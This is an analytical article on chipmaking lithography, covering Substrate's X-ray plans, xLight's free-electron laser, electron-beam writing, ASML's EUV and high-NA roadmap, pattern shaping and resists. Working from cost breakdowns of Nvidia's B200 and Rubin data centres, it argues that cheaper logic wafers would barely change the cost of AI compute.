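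Substrate does not appear to have shown a working chip by late 2026. Coverage from around May still relied on results from the previous autumn, and 莊 reported that experts expected volume production to take at least another five years. Substrate itself aims to have the first customer designs ready for manufacture in 2028.

### Fewer photons, more blur

Shorter wavelengths bring physical problems that a better machine can't simply engineer away. They start with the energy of a single photon:

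photon energy (in eV) ≈ 1,240 / wavelength (in nm)

A photon carries about 92 electronvolts (eV) at 13.5 nm and about 190 eV near 6.5 nm. A resist's dose is measured as energy, so if each photon carries twice as much, half as many deliver the same dose. With fewer photons, random variation in where they land, called shot noise, has more effect. When a feature absorbs N photons on average, the number typically varies by about √N.

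Suppose a contact hole is 12 nm square, the dose is 30 millijoules per square centimetre and the resist absorbs a fifth of the photons. At a wavelength of 13.5 nm, the hole absorbs about 590 photons, with a typical variation of 4%. At 6.5 nm, it absorbs about 280, with a variation of 6%.

A difference of two percentage points matters because a large chip has so many holes. Out of every billion, roughly 300 will get less light than the average by five standard deviations or more, a shortfall of at least 21% at 13.5 nm and 30% at 6.5 nm. A hole that gets too little light may not open, and one closed hole can ruin a chip. Patel and colleagues call random defects of this kind a potential hard wall for further shrinking.

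Doubling the dose restores the number of photons, and accelerators are good at producing a lot of light. Substrate describes its source as billions of times brighter than the sun, but it does not appear to have published the dose it uses or the number of wafers its machine can process in an hour. Without both figures, outsiders can't tell whether the source produces enough light.

Extra light does not reduce blur. When an X-ray photon hits the resist, it knocks loose a fast electron, which sets off a cascade of slower ones. These slower electrons cause most of the chemical changes as they travel through the resist, so the pattern spreads beyond the spot where the photon arrived. It spreads further as the photon energy rises. Substrate's images are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that blur still permits 12 nm features at whatever wavelength the company uses.

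X-rays can also pass through the resist and the film beneath it and damage parts of the chip that the factory has already made. Patel and colleagues say that even low-energy X-rays can damage the thin insulating layer in a transistor and the treated silicon around it. Factories make the transistors first and add the wiring on top, so using X-rays for every layer would expose the finished transistors repeatedly. Raising the dose to reduce shot noise would make the damage worse.

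Materials are another obstacle. According to Tom's Hardware, existing resists suit EUV's lower photon energy, so Substrate will have to invent a new resist and produce it in volume. If the machine uses masks, they will also have to withstand X-rays.

Even a perfect single exposure might not replace multipatterning on every layer. In the film-and-etch method, the thickness of a deposited film sets the final width of a line, and engineers can adjust the deposition and etching to smooth out roughness left by the exposure. Patel and colleagues think factories may therefore keep using the method on some layers where one exposure could resolve the pattern, which would eliminate the saving on those layers.

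Substrate does not appear to have answered these objections publicly. According to Patel and colleagues, it accepts that it faces a lot of "development and scaling pain" before it has a production machine. It says it is keeping quiet about the technology to protect it from theft.

### One light source for many machines

xLight's plan is more modest. The company, whose executive chairman is the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, wants to replace the part of an EUV machine that makes the light and leave the rest alone. The mirrors, the masks, the resist and the mechanism that moves the wafer would all stay.

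Finer features need a higher dose, which slows the machine down unless the light source also becomes more powerful. An article in the American Physical Society's *2024 Newsletter* (2024) therefore ties EUV's financial viability closely to the power of its source. A more powerful source could make the machine faster at the same dose, or reduce shot noise without slowing it down.

xLight would produce the light with a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through an undulator, a long row of magnets with alternating poles. As in Substrate's machine, the electrons swerve and radiate. In a free-electron laser, the radiation also pushes the electrons into thin bunches, which then radiate in step and produce a much stronger beam. The wavelength depends on the magnets and on the energy of the electrons:

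wavelength ≈ (magnet period / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here the magnet period is the distance over which the pattern of magnets repeats, K measures their strength, and γ is the energy of an electron divided by its energy at rest (0.511 million eV). The wavelength is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling the electron energy cuts it to a quarter. Operators can tune the laser by changing this energy, but shorter wavelengths need bigger accelerators.

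To make the accelerator smaller, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Cavity-based compact light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography* that the laser use a harmonic, which is light whose wavelength is the main wavelength divided by a whole number n. The main wavelength can then be n times as long, and by the formula the electrons need only 1/√n of the energy. Their design runs at about 330 million eV, and they estimate it would produce about 2 kW of EUV light.

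A bigger design from KEK, Japan's accelerator laboratory, is intended to produce more than 10 kW of light. It accelerates electrons to 800 million eV, uses them to make the light, then sends them back through the accelerator so that they slow down and return most of their energy. According to *The Development of Energy-Recovery Linacs* (2022), this reduces the power of the discarded beam from 8 MW to 100 kW. Without recovery, the discarded beam would carry hundreds of times as much power as the light.

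xLight would put its laser outside the factory, in an installation of about 100 by 50 metres, and pipe the light in like any other utility. One system could supply 16 EUV machines according to xLight's *Utility-Scale Light For The Whole Fab* and up to 20 according to xLight's *EUV Lithography Explained*. The company also promises each machine up to four times the power of ASML's present tin source.

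These promises are demanding in combination. ASML's source now delivers around 500 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*. Four times that for 16 machines comes to 32 kW, before any losses in the mirrors that share out the beam:

4 × 500 × 16 = 32,000 watts

That is about three times KEK's goal of 10 kW. As a precedent, xLight (2024) cites a free-electron laser at the Jefferson Lab in Virginia that reached 10 kW, but it produced infrared light, which requires electrons of much lower energy. xLight may not intend to give every machine full power at once.

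Reliability would matter more than it does now, because a shared laser's failure could stop all 16 EUV machines, while a tin source's failure stops only one. xLight's slides give the availability of one-off laboratory machines as 90%, and xLight's *Applying FEL Technologies To Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes two identical lasers for each site. If each laser had 90% availability, they failed independently, and either could carry the full load, both would be down 1% of the time, or three to four days a year.

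xLight claims a reduction of about 50% in cost per wafer. Gelsinger's own figures make this hard to explain by speed alone. He expects 30 to 40% more wafers from each machine, as Jacobs reports in *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*. At 35%, the purchase cost of the machine per wafer would fall by about a quarter:

1 − 1 / 1.35 ≈ 26%

The machine is only part of the cost of a wafer, so most of the claimed 50% saving would have to come from better yield and simpler patterning, both of which xLight also promises. Patel and colleagues expect an incremental gain, because an EUV machine with four times the light would soon run into other limits, such as how fast it can move the wafer and how hot its mirrors get.

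xLight says its laser could eventually reach wavelengths as short as 2 nm. That would be a different business from supplying existing machines, whose mirrors have coatings that reflect light only around 13.5 nm. A shorter wavelength would need new mirrors and a new machine around them, and it would bring the same shot noise and blur that Substrate faces.

Because xLight keeps the rest of the machine, it also needs ASML's cooperation. ASML gives xLight basic support but expects its own tin sources to be powerful enough, according to Bits&Chips' *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*.

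The American government has been more enthusiastic. In 2026 the Commerce Department finalized a $150 million award to xLight for a prototype in Albany, New York (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*). *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was in talks in June to raise another $350 million. Gelsinger hopes to produce the first wafers by 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, free-electron lasers will probably need a decade or more to rival tin sources in factories.

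Inversion Semiconductor, another American start-up, has ambitions closer to Substrate's. Li (2026) reports in *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* that the start-up says its accelerator-based machine could combine shorter wavelengths with higher throughput than EUV. The company does not appear to have published any printed patterns.

### Writing with electrons

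Electron beams can already draw finer lines than EUV machines can print. The electrons have a wavelength far below a nanometre, so diffraction hardly matters, and electric and magnetic fields steer the beam, so it needs no mask. Makers of masks and imprint templates rely on these beams. Chip factories don't use them to pattern wafers in volume because a single beam has to draw every feature in turn, which is much slower than projecting a whole field at once.

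The writing time follows from the charge that the resist needs:

time = dose × area / beam current

At a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a 10-nanoampere beam would take more than a million seconds, or about 12 days, to write one layer on a 300 mm wafer if the pattern covered half the wafer (about 353 square centimetres). An EUV machine that processes 220 wafers an hour takes 16 seconds per wafer.

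A stronger beam would be faster, but electrons repel one another, so the more of them there are in a narrow beam, the more they scatter and blur the spot. A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose, but then shot noise becomes a problem here too. Even 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre puts only about 270 electrons on a 12 nm square.

Engineers can get around the repulsion by splitting the current among many beams. On the same assumptions, writing 100 wafers an hour would take about 29,000 beams, even if moving and aligning the wafer took no time. Heise online reports that the machines that write masks already use hundreds of thousands of beams, so that number is within reach. Those machines still take hours to write a mask, because each beam carries very little current and accurate masks need a large dose.

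A machine that builds up the pattern from dots 5 nm wide would also have to control its beams at nearly 3,000 trillion positions on each wafer. At 100 wafers an hour, it would have to switch them correctly about 80 trillion times a second. Engineers have worked on electron-beam writing for chip production for more than 20 years, but heise online says the industry still considers it too slow.

Beams of neutral atoms, such as helium, would avoid the repulsion. A helium atom at room temperature has a wavelength of less than a tenth of a nanometre, and it stops at the surface of the resist, so it can't harm the layers underneath. But ordinary electric fields can't steer neutral atoms, so the machine has to form the pattern another way, for example with a mask full of tiny holes. Atom-beam start-ups do not appear to have published results for a complete chip layer.

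Multibeam, a California company, sells electron-beam machines for work where speed matters less. In each machine, several columns with their own electron optics write on different parts of the wafer at once. Multibeam says the first order from Taiwan for its new MBX model came from National Tsing Hua University.

In July 2026 Multibeam signed a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for $140 million in proposed funding for advanced packaging, specifically for finer connections between the chips in a package. The company says its technology can cut the power those connections use by more than ten times (Multibeam, 2026). Direct writing suits packaging because the wiring is much coarser than the finest layers of a processor, so the beams have less detail to draw, and because engineers can change a design without paying for new masks.

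The letter of intent, which is not yet an award, accounts for more than two thirds of the "up to $205 million" that Multibeam (2026) counts as its recent funding and financing. If the project succeeds, AI systems might use less electricity to move data between chips, but their logic wafers would cost the same.

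## The case for improving the machines factories already use

ASML and the largest chip makers think the cheapest way to get more out of lithography is to keep improving EUV. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have already paid for their EUV machines and inspection tools, and their factories have EUV masks and resists, and engineers who know how to use them. A company that switches to X-rays or imprinting has to replace much of that and learn a new process. Harry Levinson, an independent lithography specialist, told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV is a financial risk for newcomers because they have to buy equipment such as mask inspection tools as well as the exposure machine.

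EUV machines are expensive, but they have also simplified production. A 7 nm process can need up to 34 patterning steps with DUV but only nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML hopes to do something similar with high-NA machines while making its standard ones faster. Other suppliers sell equipment and materials that get more out of each exposure.

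### More light, more wafers

In an EUV machine, a carbon dioxide laser turns microscopic tin droplets into plasma, which emits the light (van Gerven, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, 2026). Mirrors direct the light onto a narrow strip of the mask. Engineers call the machine a scanner because the mask and the wafer move in step, so that the strip sweeps over the whole pattern. The wafer then moves on to the next field.

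The time needed to expose a field depends on the light:

exposure time = dose × area / power at the wafer

Doubling the light source's power halves the exposure time, and so does using a resist that needs half the dose. Eventually, though, the stages that carry the mask and the wafer can't move any faster. The mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer because the optics shrink its image to a quarter of the size. Brighter light also doesn't shorten the time it takes to load and align the wafer.

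Heat also limits how powerful the light source can be. The mirrors absorb much of the light, so a stronger source heats them more and wears out their reflective coatings sooner. The mask has the same problem. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023) warned in *ASML Dilemma* that wear might become unacceptable above 600 watts. Replacing mirrors often would be costly because they are among the machine's most expensive parts.

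The first production EUV light source delivered about 250 watts, enough for about 125 wafers an hour, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*. Machines were available only about 90% of the time. ASML's strongest commercial source now delivers 600 watts, and the company demonstrated 1,000 watts in February 2026. To reach 1,000 watts, ASML used stronger laser pulses, raised the tin droplet rate from 60,000 to 100,000 a second and changed the shape of each droplet before the main pulse. The laser system hits tin 300,000 times a second, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, which works out to three pulses per droplet.

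Evertiq (2026) reports that ASML's lead technologist for light sources told Reuters the system can sustain 1,000 watts under the conditions customers require. A spokesperson told van Gerven that nothing now prevents it from being turned into a product. ASML expects the stronger source to raise throughput from 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by 2030. Two thirds more light would thus produce about 50% more wafers, because it shortens only the exposure step.

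This also weakens the case for xLight's free-electron laser. Van Gerven argues that if ASML's own source provides enough light, rival sources will have to compete on reliability, electricity use or total cost.

ASML's roadmap for standard EUV machines, as Tom's Hardware gives it, extends well beyond the current model:

| Machine | Expected | Wafers an hour | Overlay error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | On sale | 220 or more | 0.9 nm or less |
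| NXE:3800F | 2027–2028 | 260 or more | 0.9 nm or less |
| NXE:4200G | 2030–2031 | 300 or more | 0.8 nm or less |
| NXE:4200H | 2032–2033 | 330 or more | 0.7 nm or less |
| NXE:4600 | About 2031 or later | 400 or more | Not announced |

The roadmap puts the machine that processes 330 wafers an hour in 2032 or 2033, later than the forecast ASML gave Reuters. Van Gerven reports an eventual goal of 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

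ASML's next machine, the NXE:3800F, should arrive in early 2027 and process 260 wafers an hour, against 230 for an upgraded NXE:3800E, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Running without a break, each new machine could make 21,600 more exposures a month in the same floor space. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own. Upgrades take the NXE:3800E from its original 195 wafers an hour to 230.

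Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California are trying to reduce the light source's electricity use. They think lasers based on the element thulium could be five to ten times as efficient as the carbon dioxide lasers in today's machines. But each exposure uses only about 6.4 kWh per wafer, so the saving would be well under a dollar per wafer for each exposure.

### The argument over high-NA

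High-NA EUV is a bigger change. It can replace several exposures with one, but the machine costs about twice as much as a standard one and exposes a field half the size. Its larger optics required either a larger mask or a smaller field, and chip makers chose the smaller field so that they could keep the 6-inch mask and the equipment built around it.

In 2023 Patel, Koch and Graphein, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that a single high-NA exposure cost more than two standard ones for every process from 3 nm to roughly 1 nm. Their model depended on the dose of light required, which rises exponentially as features shrink. The two coarser patterns used in double patterning each need far less light, so a standard machine can print both at full speed. A high-NA machine has to print the finest features directly, and the high dose slows it down.

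Today's prices and speeds give a similar picture. A high-NA machine costs about $400 million and processes 175 wafers an hour, while a standard one costs about $200 million and processes 220, so the purchase cost per exposure is about 2.5 times as high:

(400 / 175) / (200 / 220) ≈ 2.5

This matches the ratio IBM found. At that ratio, high-NA probably saves money only where it replaces at least three standard exposures. Patel and Koch expected only a few metal layers of Intel's 14A process, due in 2028, to meet that condition. The saving on those layers would be small compared with the cost of a chip with around 100 layers.

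ASML replies that the comparison is premature. On a July 2026 investor call, transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), management said that each new generation of its machines is meant to lower the cost of patterning once it matures, and that standard EUV went through the same phase in 2018 and 2019. This is plausible, since ASML can still improve the machine's speed and reliability. But SemiAnalysis found double patterning cheaper even after allowing for planned improvements to the light source and stages.

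Chip makers have lost money by moving to EUV too early and by moving too late. Samsung had the lowest costs for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, until it adopted EUV too soon, according to SemiAnalysis. Micron kept using DUV and overtook it. Intel waited too long with processors. It stayed with DUV while TSMC moved to EUV, and it lost customers to TSMC within a few years, according to Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026).

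This time Intel has moved first, putting more than a million wafers through high-NA machines, though that total includes tool testing and research (ASML, 2026). Its laptop processors with high-NA layers match the yields of those made with standard EUV, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). These chips show that the machine works in a factory, but they are weaker evidence about cost, because Intel has approved both kinds of machine for the same layers and can use high-NA simply to increase output.

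TSMC took longer to commit. In the spring of 2026 it called the machines too expensive and introduced two new processes that don't use them, both for mass production in 2029. In September it committed to high-NA from 2030, as van Gerven reports in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (2026). That date fits the SemiAnalysis model well. In that model, the cost gap closes in the 2030s, when chip makers stack parts of the transistor on top of one another instead of shrinking them further. The dose then stops rising while light sources and resists continue to improve.

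Memory makers are moving sooner. Samsung plans to use high-NA for DRAM production by 2028, according to ASML (2026), and SK Hynix has the same target. Micron has ordered machines but has not set a date. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Reuters that high-NA is easier for memory makers to adopt because their dies are smaller. A small die fits easily into the half-size field that high-NA machines expose.

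In September 2026, four customers were running a total of ten high-NA machines, and three more were on the way. Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that wider adoption now depends more on whether chip makers can justify the added cost than on what the optics can do.

The largest AI processors are a problem for high-NA machines because they nearly fill a standard field. Intel's customers can either arrange a design to fit the smaller high-NA field or have Intel stitch two exposures together. Intel and ASML say stitching carries no penalty, because a high-NA layer lines up with a standard EUV layer to within 0.6 nm. Patel and Koch still doubted that chip designers would accept stitching, and expected at least some restrictions on what designers could place near the seam.

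A 12-inch mask would restore the full field. Intel has estimated that it would raise the machine's productivity by 23 to 50%, and ASML expects a gain of up to 40%, as 박 and 황 report in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'[종합]* (2026). But most of the equipment that makes, cleans, inspects and carries masks handles only the 6-inch size, so the industry would have to replace it. ASML and TSMC are aiming for a pilot line by 2031 and production readiness by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Even if they meet that schedule, the full cost advantage of high-NA won't reach the largest AI chips for about seven years.

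### Getting more from each exposure

Factories can also reduce the number of exposures, or the dose each one needs, without buying a new lithography machine. Pattern shaping has the clearest published savings. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, announced a machine for it called Sculpta in 2023. After the factory develops the resist and etches through the thin film beneath it, Sculpta sweeps a ribbon of plasma across the wafer at an angle. The plasma lengthens an opening in one direction and barely changes its width. Applied says the ratio of added length to added width can be 20 to 1, according to Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, *EUV Requirements Halved?* (2023).

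This helps where two lines must end very close together, which normally takes a second mask. With Sculpta, the factory can print the lines in one exposure with a wide gap between them, then stretch both until the gap is narrow enough. It can lengthen vias in the same way. Applied also says the process removes over 90% of the random "bridges" of leftover material that can connect neighbouring lines.

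The main candidates for shaping are a processor's finest metal layers and the vias between them. Patel and colleagues wrote that one manufacturer would use shaping on metal layers in a process due to enter volume production in late 2024 or 2025. Shaping can't bring parallel lines closer together, so it replaces only some kinds of multipatterning. It may also help alongside high-NA, because IBM found that a single high-NA exposure might not put line ends close enough together.

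Applied estimates that replacing one round of EUV patterning saves $50 per wafer in manufacturing costs, plus $250 million of equipment for a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years of production, the equipment comes to another $42 per wafer:

250,000,000 / (100,000 × 60) ≈ $42

The total is about $92. Patel and colleagues thought a 2 nm process might have more than ten EUV multipatterning steps. If shaping could replace ten rounds, it would save about $920, or 3% of the $30,000 price of a 2 nm wafer. That figure is optimistic, because shaping doesn't suit every layer and the estimates come from Applied, which sells the machine. Patel and colleagues' figures are different.

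Directed self-assembly uses chemistry to form the fine lines. The factory coats the wafer with a material whose molecules each consist of two different polymer chains joined end to end. The two chains repel each other but can't separate, so when the factory heats the film, they arrange themselves into alternating stripes. The length of the chains sets the width of the stripes, and a pattern printed underneath guides their direction. The factory then removes one of the polymers and uses the other as a stencil.

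The guiding pattern can be coarser than the finished lines, which may save an exposure. It can also be rough and printed with a low dose, because the polymers smooth out some of the errors. The method suits closely spaced parallel lines and regular arrays of holes. A processor's irregular wiring would still need extra cuts, and a flaw in how the stripes line up can ruin a circuit. Patel and Koch said in 2025 that self-assembly was gaining ground, but chip makers do not appear to have published figures showing savings on any production layer.

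New resists could help more widely, since every exposure needs one. In the usual EUV resists, the light releases acid, which spreads through the film and triggers further reactions. This makes the resist sensitive, but the spreading acid blurs the pattern. Metal-oxide resists absorb more of the light and resist etching better, so the film can be thinner. High-NA machines need thin films because the depth over which the image stays sharp falls with the square of the NA. Going from 0.33 to 0.55 leaves little more than a third of it:

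(0.33 / 0.55)² = 0.36

Patel and Koch therefore expect factories to adopt metal-oxide resists together with high-NA machines for a few layers, such as the finest metal lines and vias.

It is less clear whether these resists reduce the dose of light needed. Semiconductor Engineering reports that traditional metal-oxide resists can need a higher dose. Lam Research, another American equipment maker, deposits its Aether resist from vapour instead of spreading it as a liquid, and says this reduces both the dose and random variation. Neither Patel and Koch nor Semiconductor Engineering gives a figure for the reduction. If a resist did cut the dose by a fifth, it would speed up exposures as much as 25% more light would, until the stages became the limit. Levinson doubts that resists can improve much more, because their molecules are now a noticeable fraction of the size of the features. Finer patterns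 will also need more photons to limit shot noise, which could cancel out any reduction in dose.

### Who keeps the savings

Even if ASML's engineering works, critics of this approach can point out that the company has no competitor in EUV and so has little reason to pass the gains on to customers. ASML uses "value-based pricing", charging according to what a machine is worth to the customer. On the July call its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the rising productivity of standard EUV machines gave the company "a pretty strong runway" for higher prices.

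Past prices support the critics. Early standard EUV machines cost €100 to €120 million and processed 160 to 170 wafers an hour, according to Hartware's *TSMC fürchtet Milliardenkosten aufgrund teurerer ASML-Anlagen* (2026). At the middle of those ranges, a machine cost about €670,000 for each wafer per hour of throughput. Current machines start at about €170 million and process 230 wafers an hour, or about €740,000 for each wafer per hour. Chip makers have gained better overlay and more output from the same floor space, but before adjusting for inflation they pay slightly more for the same throughput.

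ASML's accounts suggest that the real price is higher still. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML took in €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, an average of €241 million. Even if two were high-NA machines at €350 million each, the others would have averaged about €227 million. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products and services, was 57.5%. If its margin on EUV machines is similar, ASML could cut their price substantially and still make money on each one.

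ASML is raising the prices of its lithography machines. In July, it told Chinese customers that DUV machines would cost at least 10% more, and TSMC resisted increases on both DUV and EUV, according to 鍾 (2026), in *The Information：ASML計劃調高曝光機價格 台積電反對*. By October, ASML had finished negotiating with its main customers. The new prices will begin to affect its results in 2027 and have their full effect from 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*, expects the increases to be passed on to Nvidia and other buyers of advanced chips, while chip manufacturing, memory and packaging are also getting more expensive.

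ASML can't raise its prices without limit, because customers who get too little of the benefit will keep using the machines they have, as TSMC did for years when it considered high-NA too expensive. ASML has also backed the 12-inch mask, although Patel and Koch calculated that selling one large-mask machine in place of two ordinary high-NA machines would probably cost it $200 to $300 million in revenue.

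A credible rival to ASML could limit prices further, even if it sold few machines, because customers could threaten to switch. They can't make that threat today for the finest layers of advanced chips, and some are already asking ASML about deliveries in 2030.

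## The case that cheaper wafers would change little

Substrate, xLight and ASML all promise cheaper wafers, but the wafer is only a small part of an AI chip's price. Memory and packaging cost more than the logic dies, the seller's margin is larger than all three combined, and the rest of the data centre adds to the cost. Sceptics conclude that even a large saving on logic wafers would barely change compute per dollar.

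### What goes into an AI chip

The most detailed public cost estimate is for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU (the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI). *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, from the research group Epoch AI, divides the cost roughly as follows. The last row is the remainder.

| Part of the chip | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
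| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Board, power parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The figure for the logic dies is easy to reproduce. Each die measures about 800 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 64 of them. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that 40 to 70% of the dies work, with 60% the most likely yield:

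2 × 17,000 / (64 × 0.6) ≈ $885

The $17,000 is the wafer price, so TSMC's own cost is lower.

The chip's 192 gigabytes (GB) of HBM cost between $14 and $17 per GB. Packaging is harder to price, so Epoch AI estimates how much of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue comes from Nvidia and divides that by the number of Blackwell chips.

Failed packages take their dies and memory with them, and Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. At 80%, every good package has to carry the cost of a quarter of a failed one:

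(900 + 2,900) × (1 / 0.8 − 1) = $950

This is the least certain part of the estimate, ranging from $420 to $1,700. Epoch AI combined all the ranges by recalculating the cost many times with randomly chosen inputs. gentic.news' *Nvidia B200 costs $6,400 to produce* gives a range of $5,700 to $7,300 for the whole chip.

About $240 of the $1,000 lost in failed packages is the cost of logic dies. Nvidia therefore spends about $1,140 on logic dies for every B200 it can sell, or 18% of the production cost.

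### A 3% saving

Reported selling prices for the B200 run from $30,000 to $40,000. Suppose the logic dies cost nothing at all, and Nvidia passed on the saving dollar for dollar. At a price of $35,000, the chip would become about 3% cheaper:

1,140 / 35,000 ≈ 3%

Halving the wafer price, as Substrate hopes to do, would save 1.6%, half of what a free wafer would save. Even free lithography would not make the wafer free, because lithography is only part of its cost.

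Epoch AI's inputs are uncertain, but not enough to change the conclusion that cheaper wafers would save little. Even if only 40% of the dies and 65% of the packages worked and the chip sold for $30,000, the logic dies would account for just 7% of the price.

The percentage is probably lower for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 per Rubin GPU, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. Each GPU again has two logic dies, this time from TSMC's 3 nm process, and Epoch AI puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000. If the dies are as large as the B200's and the yields are similar, the dies for each finished GPU cost about $1,300, including dies lost in packaging, or a little over 2% of the GPU's price.

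No one appears to have published a cost breakdown for Rubin as detailed as the one for the B200. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports an estimate that memory makes up about 62% of the cost of a Rubin "superchip", a module that combines GPUs with an ordinary processor (CPU). The figure for the Blackwell equivalent was 53%.

### Memory is taking a larger share

The B200 isn't an unusual case. In Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, the group estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the parts of their AI chips:

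| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

These shares are uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate of logic's share in late 2025 falls to 9% if logic costs are at the low end of their range and all other costs are at the high end, and rises to 19% in the reverse case.

Memory's share is higher here than in the B200 breakdown partly because Epoch AI counts the memory lost in failed packages as memory. Newer chips also carry more memory. The B300, an improved B200, has 288 GB of HBM. Between 2024 and 2025, the four companies' spending on logic dies rose from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion, while spending on HBM grew faster, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion.

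Memory has become much more expensive since then. *AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the investment research firm Bernstein, forecasts that the price of the newest type of HBM will rise from $16.63 per GB to $48 in 2027. At that price, the 288 GB in a Rubin GPU would cost about $13,800, more than ten times as much as its logic dies.

SemiAnalysis estimates that memory of all kinds will account for about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year*. The research firm TrendForce forecasts a share of 68% by 2027, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant capex by 2027* (2026). That forecast is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's figures, which imply that memory and storage make up about 24%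 of the cost of a Rubin data centre.

Memory dies are also made from wafers, so a cheaper way to print memory would reduce a much larger cost than a cheaper way to print logic.

### The rest of the data centre

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips inside larger systems. A standard Rubin rack, a cabinet of servers, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Rasgon and colleagues estimate that it costs $9.1 million. A one-gigawatt data centre can run about 3,557 of these racks. The table shows their costs per rack multiplied by 3,557, plus the cost of the building. It includes construction and equipment but not operating costs.

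| Part of a Rubin data centre | Billions of dollars per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, without HBM | 14.1 | 30% |
| HBM | 3.9 | 8% |
| CPUs and their memory | 3.5 | 7% |
| Networking | 4.5 | 10% |
| Storage | 4.6 | 10% |
| Other equipment in the racks | 1.8 | 4% |
| Electrical and cooling equipment for the building | 11.2 | 24% |
| Land and building | 3.8 | 8% |
| Total (parts rounded) | 47.3 | |

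Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar split per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

At $1,300 per GPU, the logic dies in the Rubin data centre cost about $330 million, or 0.7% of the total. For a Blackwell data centre, which Rasgon and colleagues put at $40.5 billion, the same calculation gives 1.2%.

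These percentages leave out some wafers, because CPUs and network switches also contain logic dies. An earlier Bernstein estimate that includes CPUs, given in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), is that TSMC receives 2.5 to 3% of the cost of a Blackwell data centre for the GPUs and about 1% more for the CPUs. The GPU share is about $2,600 per GPU, so it probably includes packaging. Even if TSMC did all of this work for free, the data centre would be only about 4% cheaper.

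Adding running costs changes the result only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. Its assumptions about electricity use and prices imply a power bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

Servers wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so the model counts 24% of their purchase price as an annual cost, compared with 13% for the building. Chips therefore make up a larger share of the annual cost than of the construction budget. If each rack uses 132 kW, as Rasgon and colleagues assume, the logic dies account for about $150 million a year, or 1.8% of the annual cost, and electricity costs four times as much as the dies.

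Logic dies also make up a small share of the hourly cost of computing. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the full cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour. At the same yearly charge of 24%, the GPU's logic dies account for less than four cents of that.

### Who would keep the saving

Even these small savings might not reach the companies that buy compute, because TSMC and Nvidia have little reason to lower their prices while demand exceeds supply.

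Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips a month, and customers would buy 130 at $35,000 each. If each chip becomes $1,000 cheaper to make, Nvidia can still make only 100, and customers still want 130 at that price. Cutting the price would add to the unfilled orders without putting any more chips into use, so Nvidia does better by keeping the $1,000. The price falls only if the lower cost leads someone to make more chips, or if a rival with chips to spare undercuts Nvidia.

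Nvidia is in roughly this position now. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The B200's margin is probably higher, at around 80%, but Nvidia earns lower margins on the other parts of the systems it sells.

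TSMC also has little competition. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 90% of the world's capacity for logic chips at 5 nm and below. The factories Substrate plans to build could offer an alternative, but Substrate would only have to charge a little less than TSMC to fill them, so it could keep most of any saving.

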